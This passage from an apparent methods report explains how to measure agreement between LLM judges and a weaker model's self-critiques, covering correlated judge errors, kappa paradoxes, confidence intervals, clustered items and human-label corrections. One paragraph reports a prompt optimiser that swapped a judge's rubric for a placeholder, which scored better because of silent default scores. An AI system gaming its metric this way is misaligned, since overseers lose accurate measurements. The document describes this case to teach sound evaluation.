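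Goel and colleagues had nine open models judge free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without reference answers. They measured how similar each judge was to each model using the multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges tended to accept a larger share of answers from models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

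Accuracy explains part of the 0.84 correlation, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble a good judge by being right. When Goel and colleagues held accuracy fixed, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but stayed significant for all nine judges. Smaller judges tended to have larger correlations. In a separate analysis of 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. These results don't prove that similarity causes the leniency. Goel and colleagues point out that proving this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

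These results concern answers, and the models are now old. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how errors in verdicts correlate. They had judges choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. The formulas above apply because there are only two possible verdicts.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, even though the models come from three companies. Two judges with 92% accuracy and this correlation would both be wrong on 4.8% of items, or about 60% of the items each gets wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.6% of items. The two judges would agree on 93.5% of items. A researcher who knew that one judge was 92% accurate and assumed independent errors would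 calculate from this agreement rate that the other was more than 100% accurate.

The independence formula is much more accurate when one judge is far stronger than the other. Between frontier models and five small open models, the average error correlation was only 0.07. The frontier judges averaged 89% accuracy and the open ones 66%. A pair with these averages would agree on about 65% of items, and the formula would put the weaker judge's accuracy at 69%, 3 points too high. But these judges were reading other models' responses, and the correlation could be higher for self-critiques if the reference model finds the weaker model's wrong answers plausible for the same reasons the weaker model did.

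The figure of 0.56, however, may be too high. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so independent judges appear to make correlated errors. If two judges were 97% accurate with independent errors, and 5% of the labels were wrong, both would appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59. This is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured. When they flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226, but they ran this test on their main group of judges, which were only about 63% accurate. Wrong labels raise the correlation much more for accurate judges, because those judges make few errors of their own.

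### Whether more judges help

If a single reference model shares too many errors with the weaker model, the obvious remedy is to use several and take the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the judges' errors. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*, the *effective number* of judges is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

If the errors are independent, *n* equals *k*, and if the judges always err together, *n* is 1. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*ρ*, so with a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges are equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent ones.

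*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common choice counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

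On 319 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges gave the same verdict, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. With independent judges of the same quality, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The majority verdict was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though identifying the best judge requires labels. Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. Using only one judge per family hardly helped either, and it lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.93. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

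The number is low partly because Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, where the majority label may be only the more popular of two reasonable readings. For comparison, he simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the hundred. These draws were independent, but by the same formula they were worth only 5.8 votes, because some items are harder than others. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

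Adding more judges made little difference. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes on the same three tasks. They also show that the number depends on what the panel is for. The same judges are worth 2.3 to 3.8 human votes if the goal is to reproduce the proportions in which people chose each label, and 4.2 to 6.5 if the measure is how varied the judges' errors are.

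The main panel in Hossain and colleagues' study had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The three frontier judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes, but their majority was right on 93.3% of the RewardBench pairs. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes and was right on 91.5%. This effective number of votes shows how much the votes repeat one another, but a researcher who used it to choose between the last two panels would have picked the less accurate one.

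For a check on self-critique, a panel is worth its cost if its majority is more accurate than the best single model, or if it shares fewer errors with the weaker model. Both conditions need testing on the calibration set. Even if neither holds, the panel's disagreements help identify the items its majority is more likely to get wrong. In Kohli's study, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items when the judges were unanimous and on 63.1% when at least one dissented. It is therefore better for people to review the split items, plus a small random sample of the unanimous ones to estimate how many errors the whole panel shares.

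Agreement among one model's repeated replies is also weak evidence of accuracy, though collecting them is cheaper than running a panel. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 replies that students had collected by running each question 50 times on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from two hard tests, GPQA in science and AIME in mathematics. Across models, prompts and tests, the rank correlation between how much a model agreed with itself and whether its most common answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

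The largest model was the most consistent, but it was no more accurate than the next largest. In 77% of cases on GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is far behind current models, so this error rate is out of date. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 was likewise more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly less accurate.

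Ding also compared the wrong answers of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 GPQA questions. Both models were wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10. Based on how often each model picked each letter, he expected about 5 such matches. The samples are tiny, and Ding warns that a few of the questions seem ambiguous or seem to have a wrong answer key. Some of the consistency was also unrelated to the content. When he shuffled the options, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of the questions.

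### When models agree with one another more than with people

Researchers often justify their choice of judge by comparing it with other models as well as with people. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to score how safe models' advice was for particular users, such as a 78-year-old with shaky hands who asks how to fix a buzzing electrical outlet. GPT-5's agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68 with human annotators, 0.82 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.83 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sun and colleagues call this "converging evidence" that GPT-5 is a reliable and unbiased judge.

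The numbers also fit another explanation, in which the models share errors that people don't make and their agreement is a warning sign. The scores ran from 1 to 5, but the arithmetic is easier for yes-or-no verdicts that split evenly. GPT-5's kappa of 0.68 with the human labels would then mean 84% agreement, and its kappa of 0.83 with Gemini would mean 91.5%. If the human labels are right, GPT-5 is 84% accurate, and it agrees with Gemini more often than it is right. By the reasoning at the start of this section, at least 7.5% of the items must be shared errors, which is nearly half of all GPT-5's errors.

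But human labels can also be wrong. The same two agreement rates would result if GPT-5 and Gemini were each about 96% accurate, the annotators were 87% accurate, and all the errors were independent. The models would then agree with each other more often than with the annotators simply because they were better at the task. The three kappas give no reason to prefer either explanation.

More human labels would help to decide between them. If every error is independent, and judges of the same kind are equally accurate, then for evenly split yes-or-no verdicts

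(judge–human kappa)² = (judge–judge kappa) × (human–human kappa).

Noise in the labels is enough to explain the gap in Sun and colleagues' figures if two annotators working separately agree with a kappa of about 0.56 (0.68² / 0.83), but not if their kappa is 0.8 or 0.9. Sun and colleagues' comparison of the judges doesn't report the kappa between human annotators.

A second test is to collect five labels per item and use the majority label. If the annotators are 87% accurate and make independent errors, the majority label will be about 98% accurate, and GPT-5's kappa with that label should rise from 0.68 to about 0.88. If the models share errors, kappa should stay near 0.68.

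Neither test can rule out errors that human annotators share, because those errors would also produce high agreement. As a third step, an expert can therefore review the items on which the models agree with one another but not with the annotators, and settle them by proof, testing or documents without seeing who gave which verdict.

Published results fit both explanations. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' scores for 300 responses had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. With labels that consistent, noise can't explain much disagreement between people and a judge. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for translation, judges' scores correlated at about 0.83 with one another and 0.65 with individual people's, while the people's scores correlated at 0.71 with one another. The same rule holds for correlations, and it predicts √(0.83 × 0.71), or 0.77,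 between judges and people. The observed 0.65 is lower, so noise accounts for only part of the disagreement. The judges also seem to share something that the people don't, or the other way round.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human labels on seven sets of graded items. The judges agreed with one another more than with the labels on all seven. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or a shared difference in strictness could cause this, and their figures suggest that the cause varies between sets. On one set of chatbot replies, the judges' average kappa with the labels was 0.53, close to the rule's prediction of roughly 0.55. On essays by language learners, it was 0.18, well below the prediction of roughly 0.44. The human raters put 36% of the essay grades in the top two levels, while none of the five judges put more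 than about 4% there. The raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, in which case the judges were applying a different standard rather than making random mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at the 84 most confident errors made by Jev, a judge model that returns probabilities instead of text. Three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these items. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected 50%, based on how often the models gave the same wrong answer to comparable items. But 72 of the 84 items had several human raters, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those, so the correct answer is in doubt for most of these "errors".

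Reading the disputed items can show what kinds of errors judges share. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges marked answers to riddles from many cultures. Their kappa with the human labels was 0.79–0.81, about as high as the agreement between people, yet the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. One cause was that individual judges rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had labelled simply as correct. If a weaker model wrongly rejected its own unusual but valid answers, judges like these would often agree with it.

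## How many items are needed and what to report

The formulas so far have treated the agreement rate as known, but a check on a sample of items only estimates it. Marro and colleagues, for example, reported 95.3% agreement for GPT-3.5 Turbo without giving a count. That rate could come from 41 matches in 43 items or from 286 in 300, and the first is much weaker evidence about how often the two models would agree on other items of the same kind.

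The Wilson interval shows how much weaker. If *p* is the agreement rate, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The table compares it with the interval from most textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Matches | Agreement rate | Wilson interval | Textbook interval |
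|---|---|---|---|
| 41 of 43 | 95.3% | 84.5–98.7% | 89.1–101.6% |
| 286 of 300 | 95.3% | 92.3–97.2% | 92.9–97.7% |
| 953 of 1,000 | 95.3% | 93.8–96.4% | 94.0–96.6% |
| 43 of 43 | 100% | 91.8–100% | 100–100% |

The textbook interval can go above 100%, and it has zero width when every item matches. If the true rate is 95%, all 43 items will match about 11% of the time, so the textbook interval will miss the true rate at least that often. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often intervals contained the true rate in 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the textbook interval contained it 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and with fewer questions it did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were also too narrow. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one contained the true rate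 about as often as they should.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook formula for evaluations with many questions. At 1,000 items, the textbook interval is nearly the same as Wilson's, so Wilson's is suitable for every check. The Python library SciPy calculates Wilson's interval in one line of code.

Both intervals account only for chance variation in which items were sampled. They don't account for the reference model's mistakes, which the next section covers, or for differences between the sample and the questions the weaker model will face in use.

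### Planning the number of items

To estimate a rate *p* to within *h* either way, a check needs about

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*h*²

items. For 95% agreement plus or minus 2 points, that is 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02², or about 456. Plus or minus 5 points takes only 73 items, and plus or minus 1 point takes 1,825. The researcher has to guess *p* in advance, and it is safer to guess low. If the agreement rate turns out to be 88% instead of 95%, the 456 items will give a margin of 3 points.

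Comparing two rates takes more items. Suppose two weaker models have true agreement rates of 88% and 91%. Each model would need about 1,640 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the two sets were unrelated. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, because some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. If the two models' matches and mismatches have a correlation of 0.5, about 820 questions are enough.

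The overall agreement rate usually matters less than a more specific figure, though, such as the share of its own errors that the weaker model catches. If that share is about 70%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1², or about 81 wrong answers. The total number of items needed to get that many depends on how often the weaker model is wrong.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Items needed for 81 wrong answers |
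|---|---|
| 50% | 162 |
| 15% | 540 |
| 5% | 1,620 |
| 2% | 4,050 |

The earlier sample of 200 answers contained only about 20 wrong ones. If the model caught 14 of them, the Wilson interval for its error-catching rate would run from 48% to 85%.

A model that catches all 20 of its errors may still miss others. If it misses a share *q* of its errors, it will catch all of *n* errors with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this *rule of three*, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3/*n* after zero misses in *n* errors, which is 15% for 20 errors. (The exact figure is 14%, since the rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples.) Showing that a model misses no more than 1% of its errors takes 300 wrong answers with no misses. If 15% of answers are wrong, collecting that many takes about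 2,000 items.

Sampling right and wrong answers separately, as described earlier, avoids most of this work, because the researcher can simply draw 81 wrong answers from a larger pool. The overall rate then has to be weighted back to the natural mix, and its margin of error becomes

*h* = *z*√(Σ *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *W* is each group's share of the natural mix, *p* is the rate within the group and *n* is the number of items sampled from it. In the earlier example with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the weighted accuracy of 89.5% has a margin of 4 points.

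Without an answer key, the same formulas apply to the reference model's rejections instead of the weaker model's true errors.

### Why the mix of verdicts has to be in the report

The first two columns below show checks on 1,000 items with 95% agreement and the same number of mismatches of each kind. In the third, the weaker model accepts everything without reading it.

| | Even mix | Few rejections | Accepts everything |
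|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 475 | 940 | 965 |
| Both reject | 475 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the weaker model accepts | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Only the reference model accepts | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| **Agreement rate** | 95% | 95% | 96.5% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| **Reference model's acceptances shared** | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| **Reference model's rejections shared** | 95% | 29% | 0% |

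In the second column, each model accepts 96.5% of the answers, so the two would agree on 93.2% of them by chance. Their actual agreement is 1.8 points higher, out of a possible 6.8, which gives a kappa of 0.26.

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. They also described a second paradox, that kappa can be higher when the two judges accept different shares of the items. Suppose that all 50 mismatches in the second column were answers that only the weaker model accepted. The weaker model would then reject 10 of the 60 answers that the reference model rejected (17%) instead of 10 of 35 (29%), yet kappa would rise from 0.26 to 0.27.

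The first paradox is a weak objection to kappa in a check on self-critique, because a kappa of 0.26 beside 95% agreement gives a researcher good reason to look at the rejections, where there really is a problem. A more serious objection is that kappa depends on the mix of items, so values from different question sets aren't comparable. Suppose a weaker model always accepts 95% of the answers the reference model accepts and rejects 70% of the answers the reference model rejects. On a set where the reference model rejects half the answers, agreement is 82.5% and kappa is 0.65. On a set where it rejects 1%, agreement rises to about 95% and kappa falls to 0.20, even though the weaker model's judgment is equally good on both sets.

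The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative that stays high when agreement is high. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average of the two judges' acceptance rates. This estimate assumes that judges guess on only some items, and that lopsided verdicts are a sign that they guessed on few. For the second column, it puts chance agreement at 6.8% instead of 93.2%. But a judge that accepts nearly everything also produces lopsided verdicts, and AC1 doesn't penalize it for this. The model that accepts everything has an AC1 of 0.96, the highest in the table. AC1 may suit a panel of experts known to be reading carefully, but in a check on self-critique, it is uncertain whether the judges are doing so.

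The simplest remedy is to report agreement separately for each verdict, as Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested in a companion paper. Their measure equals F1 calculated once for acceptances and once for rejections, and it treats the two judges alike. The last two rows of the table instead give shares of the reference model's verdicts, which are easier to interpret when one model is checking the other.

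Agreement by verdict also has drawbacks. It takes two numbers, since a model that rejects everything will share 100% of the rejections. The rarer verdict also usually has a wide interval. If the models agree on 10 of 35 rejections, for example, the interval runs from 16% to 45%. That width is still useful, because it shows how little a check with 1,000 items has established about the errors.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in real scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored responses from an AI coach for dental hygiene students on a five-point scale. The two models gave the same score on 92% of responses for relevance but only 44% for correctness. Yet their rankings of the responses were about equally correlated, at 0.56 for relevance and 0.58 for correctness. Each model had given the top relevance score more than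 90% of the time, so they would have matched on about 85% of responses even if their scores were unrelated. DeShong and colleagues warn that scores near the ceiling inflate exact agreement and depress rank correlations, so a low correlation can't by itself show that a judge is poor.

### The rule for medical tests

Medical regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades, because a company with a new test often has only an older, imperfect one to compare it with. The FDA asks for the full four-cell table and for positive and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity. It also asks for a 95% interval for each, a description of the older method and how it was performed, and every result as both a fraction and a percentage.

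The earlier example of 220 people showed one of the FDA's reasons, that two tests can agree and both be wrong. The other reason is that agreement changes with the share of people who have the condition. In the example, 51 of the 220 people have it. When the guidance quadruples the number of healthy people and leaves the behaviour of both tests unchanged, overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, while positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%.

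This second change may be surprising, because reporting by class is supposed to remove the effect of the mix. It is caused by the older test's false alarms, which make up 4 of its 44 positive results in the original group and 16 of its 56 in the larger one. The new test correctly disagrees with most of them. Reference models also raise false alarms when they reject sound answers. If the weaker model is rarely wrong, these mistakes will make up a large part of the reference model's rejections, and the weaker model will seem to miss errors that don't exist. Agreement by verdict should therefore be reported with the mix of verdicts, and even then it may not carry over to another set of questions.

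The example also shows that estimates based on the scarce class are less precise. The interval for overall agreement is 92.4–97.8%. The interval for positive percent agreement is 78.8–96.4%, more than three times as wide, because the older test found only 44 positives.

Percent agreement also depends on which judge's count is the denominator. Dividing by the new test's 45 positives instead of the older test's 44 would change the 90.9% to 88.9%. The difference is small here, but it can be large when one judge rejects far more than the other, so the FDA asks companies to state which calculation they did.

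The FDA warns that dropping unclear results will probably bias the figures, so it suggests calculating everything twice, counting the unclear results as positive the first time and negative the second. A researcher can do the same with "unsure" verdicts, in addition to calculating the main rate, which counts them as mismatches. If the conclusion changes, there are too many unsure items to ignore.

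The other warning is about *discrepant resolution*, in which a third test settles the cases where the first two disagree and the company corrects the table to match. In the FDA's example, this would raise agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The corrected figure cannot be lower than the original, because the third test rechecks only the mismatches. Even flipping a coin for each of the nine mismatches would raise agreement to about 98% on average. Agreement is inflated in the same way if a researcher has a person settle the mismatches between two models and then counts the ones where the weaker model was right as matches. The verdicts on the mismatches are worth reporting, but in a separate table, with the original four cells unchanged.

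The comparison with medical tests isn't perfect, because the FDA has to allow for a new test being better than the old one, in which case poor agreement would be a good sign. Poor agreement is less likely to be a good sign when the reference model is much stronger than the model it checks. But the stronger model still makes mistakes, so the rule still applies.

### Several answers to the same question

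The calculations above assume that the items are independent, which is often false. In Marro and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 wrote 44 questions and judged up to seven answers to each, or up to 308 answers in total. If it misinterpreted one of its own questions, it could misjudge every answer to that question, so seven verdicts on one question provide less information than seven verdicts on different questions.

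The formula for the effective number of judges also applies to answers to the same question. The correlation here is between the two models' agreement on one answer and their agreement on another answer to the same question. If the correlation is 0.3, seven answers count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.3) = 2.5 independent items, and the 308 items from 44 questions count as 44 × 2.5 = 110. At 95% agreement, the Wilson interval widens from 92–97% to 89–98%.

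A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests whose questions come in groups, first treating every question as independent and then adjusting for the groups. The last column below is the number of independent questions that would give the adjusted standard error.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Unadjusted error | Adjusted error | Worth about |
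|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,040 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,850 |
| MGSM (maths problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

For MGSM, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. The figures are based on whether answers were right, and the correlation for agreement between two judges could be higher or lower. A large number of items can be misleading. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures a model less precisely. Miller therefore recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions.

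A check on self-critique avoids the problem if the weaker model answers each question once and gives one verdict. The problem returns if the researcher samples several answers per question, translates or rephrases the questions, or counts each step or alleged fault as an item. For example, Vals AI's test of its legal judges had 341 criteria but only 45 answers.

To calculate the adjusted standard error, each match is scored 1 and each mismatch 0. A question's total is the sum of its scores after subtracting the overall agreement rate from each. The adjusted standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared totals, divided by the number of items. When mismatches cluster in one question, its total is far from zero and the error grows. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this calculation and includes tools for planning sample sizes.

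Resampling by question is an alternative that also works for kappa and F1:

1. Draw 44 questions at random from the 44 in the check, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all seven answers to each question drawn, and recalculate the agreement rate, kappa and agreement by verdict.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 values of each measure. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

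*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for questions with several paraphrases and calls it the standard remedy. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small, so correct confidence intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

DeShong and colleagues seem to have overlooked this, though they are otherwise careful about intervals. They compared judges on up to 400 responses, written by two versions of the coach to the same 200 scenarios, but resampled the responses individually. If the judges' results on the two responses to a scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the intervals should have been about 14% wider. That would not change much here, but their rule for keeping a judge depends on whether an interval includes zero, and one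 of the intervals ended at +0.0001.

Resampling does not fully solve the problem when there are few questions. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, the adjusted standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow for small samples. Only a Bayesian model of the groups, for which they provide code, had the right coverage at every sample size. For 44 questions, the Wilson interval with the effective number of items, as above, is a rough alternative.

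Rerunning the models on the same questions helps less than adding questions. In an example from Miller where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging two runs per question cuts the variance of the score by a third, but even an unlimited number of runs can't cut it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this problem. It removes the variation between runs, but in one of Miller's examples it also triples the variation between questions.

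### How recent papers report small checks

Papers on other topics often include a small check of a judge in an appendix, usually described in two or three sentences. Three papers from 2026 show which conclusions such short descriptions can and can't support.

Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AudioRSI*, trained a model to reason about sound recordings, with the model's own judgments as a critic forming part of the reward. To test those judgments, they showed three people four pairs of reasoning paths without telling them which model wrote each path or which one the critic preferred. All three agreed with the critic on all four pairs. They decline to report an agreement coefficient for so few cases and make no claim about agreement at scale.

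That is the right decision. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 4 runs from 51% to 100%, and a critic that flipped a coin would match all four labels one time in 16. The interval also assumes a random sample, but Fan and colleagues present the cases as illustrations. In three of the four pairs, only the better reasoning reached the right answer, so the critic could have picked it by checking the answers alone. They disclose this too. They are less cautious in the introduction, where they list the audit under evidence that self-judgment works.

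In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3 70B to score answers against a key from 0 to 1, and compared its scores with GPT-4o's on 100 items. The two models gave identical scores on 93 items. On 5 others, their scores differed but fell on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off. They gave opposite labels on the remaining 2, and a person who inspected those items agreed with GPT-4o both times.

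Giving the three counts is much better than reporting "high agreement", because readers can calculate that the labels matched on 98% of items, with an interval of 93–99%. But they can't calculate agreement by verdict, because Hamidieh and colleagues don't say how many of these 100 answers were accepted and how many were rejected. In the main experiments, the share that Llama accepted ranged from 12% to 97%, depending on the task and the model. Suppose both conflicts were wrong answers that Llama accepted and GPT-4o rejected. If GPT-4o rejected 50 of the 100 answers, Llama rejected 96% of them too. If GPT-4o rejected only 4, Llama rejected half of them. One more sentence, giving the count for each of the four combinations of verdicts, would have let readers calculate this agreement.

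The inspection has the limitation the FDA describes. It shows that GPT-4o was right on 2 items but leaves the 98 matches untested. In a separate audit that partly makes up for this, Hamidieh and colleagues compared Llama's labels with a person's on 100 answers and found less than 6% disagreement. If there were 5 disagreements, the interval for agreement would be 89–98%.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that improve their own prompts, including one that rates code quality. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories in that system's benchmark. Wahi then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. He says that most of his results therefore measure agreement with a model's labels, and that he accepted this because the alternative was no benchmark.

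Without that disclosure, readers would have taken all 54 labels for expert judgments. Separate results for the two groups would have been even more useful. If a judge matched the engineers' scores on 12 of their 15 directories, the interval would be 55–93%. Adding the other 39 would narrow the interval, but it would no longer measure agreement with the engineers alone. The 0.3-point figure may also be too optimistic, because Wahi adjusted the model until it fitted those 15 directories and it might fit new ones less well.

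The same paper shows why readers need to know what happened to unusable replies. An automatic optimiser replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without scores, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 each time. Because the human scores averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement. A count of unusable replies would have exposed the problem.

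DeShong and colleagues do publish such counts. One of their judges, Gemma 4 31B, failed to give 137 of its 8,400 scores, and the gaps affected 10% of the responses. They also disclose that they set the cut-off for keeping a judge after seeing the results, and that any cut-off from 2 to 6 of the 7 measures would have led to the same decisions. Researchers sometimes can't avoid choosing a rule late, and the best way to limit the damage is to show that other rules give the same answer.

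### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate every rate from the report and see what it rests on. That requires the following:

- **The items.** Where the questions came from, how the researcher chose them, whose answers the weaker model judged, and how many answers there were to each question.
- **The setup.** The dated version of each model, the prompts and settings, and whether the reference model saw the self-critiques.
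- **The losses.** How many items the researcher planned, how many both models judged, and how many dropped out through refusals, unreadable replies or "unsure" verdicts.
- **The four cells**, as counts, before anyone settles the mismatches.
- **The agreement rate**, as a fraction and a percentage, with a 95% interval that allows for groups of related items. Beside it goes the rate that a model would get by always giving the more common verdict.
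- **Agreement by verdict**, with the reference model's acceptances and rejections as the denominators and an interval for each. Kappa is optional, but it should never appear without the four cells.
- **The evidence about the reference model**, meaning its results on items with trusted labels, and who or what supplied those labels.
- **The decisions made late.** Any rule, cut-off or exclusion that the researcher chose after seeing the results.

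If space allows, a file with both verdicts on every item is better than any summary, because readers can then calculate whatever the report leaves out. All the essential numbers still fit in one paragraph. Here is an invented example:

> The weaker model answered 600 questions, drawn at random from a pool of 8,000, and judged each of its answers once. From a pilot, we expected the reference model to reject about 15% of answers, so 600 questions would give enough rejections to estimate agreement on them to within about 10 points. The weaker model refused 6 questions. The reference model judged the other 594 answers without seeing the self-critiques and replied "unsure" to 18. Both models accepted 470 answers and both rejected 58. The weaker model accepted 31 that the reference model rejected, and rejected 17 that the reference model accepted. Counting "unsure" as a mismatch, they agreed on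 528 of 594 answers (88.9%, 95% Wilson interval 86.1–91.2%). Without the unsure items, they agreed on 528 of 576 (91.7%, 89.1–93.7%; kappa 0.66). A model that accepted everything would have agreed with the reference model on 487 of 594 (82.0%). The weaker model accepted 470 of the 487 answers that the reference model accepted (96.5%, 94.5–97.8%) and rejected 58 of the 89 that it rejected (65.2%, 54.8–74.3%). These agreement figures do not measure accuracy. On 150 other answers from the same pool, which two mathematicians had labelled, the reference model accepted 97 of 100 correct answers (91.5–99.0%) and rejected 42 of 50 incorrect ones (71.5–91.7%). We fixed all the rules before running either model. The appendix lists the model versions, settings and prompts, with both verdicts on every item.

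## Correcting the result with human labels

Estimating accuracy from an agreement rate requires human labels for some items, but far from all of them. People can label a modest calibration set to estimate how often the reference model errs in each direction, then use simple algebra to remove the average effect of those errors.

The reference model *endorses* a self-critique if both give the same verdict on the answer. Its sensitivity is the share of correct self-critiques that it endorses, and its specificity is the share of wrong ones that it doesn't. A wrong self-critique that it endorses is a shared error, so low specificity means many shared errors.

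### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Let *θ* be the true accuracy of the self-critiques, *p* the share that the reference model endorses, *q*₁ its sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. Endorsements come from two groups:

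- Correct self-critiques make up a share *θ* of the total, and the reference model endorses *q*₁ of them.
- Wrong self-critiques make up 1 − *θ*, and it endorses 1 − *q*₀ of them.

By the law of total probability, the overall share is the sum of the two:

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The formula works only if *q*₀ + *q*₁ is greater than 1, which means the reference model endorses correct self-critiques more often than wrong ones.

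Suppose the reference model endorses 88% of 500 self-critiques. On 50 correct and 50 wrong self-critiques that people have labelled, its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity 0.70. (Fifty items can really only give 0.94 or 0.96, but 0.95 keeps the arithmetic simple.) The corrected accuracy is

(0.88 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.58 / 0.65 = 89.2%.

These are the numbers of self-critiques that the correction implies.

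| | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct self-critiques** | 424 | 22 | 446 |
| **Wrong self-critiques** | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| **Total** | 440 | 60 | 500 |

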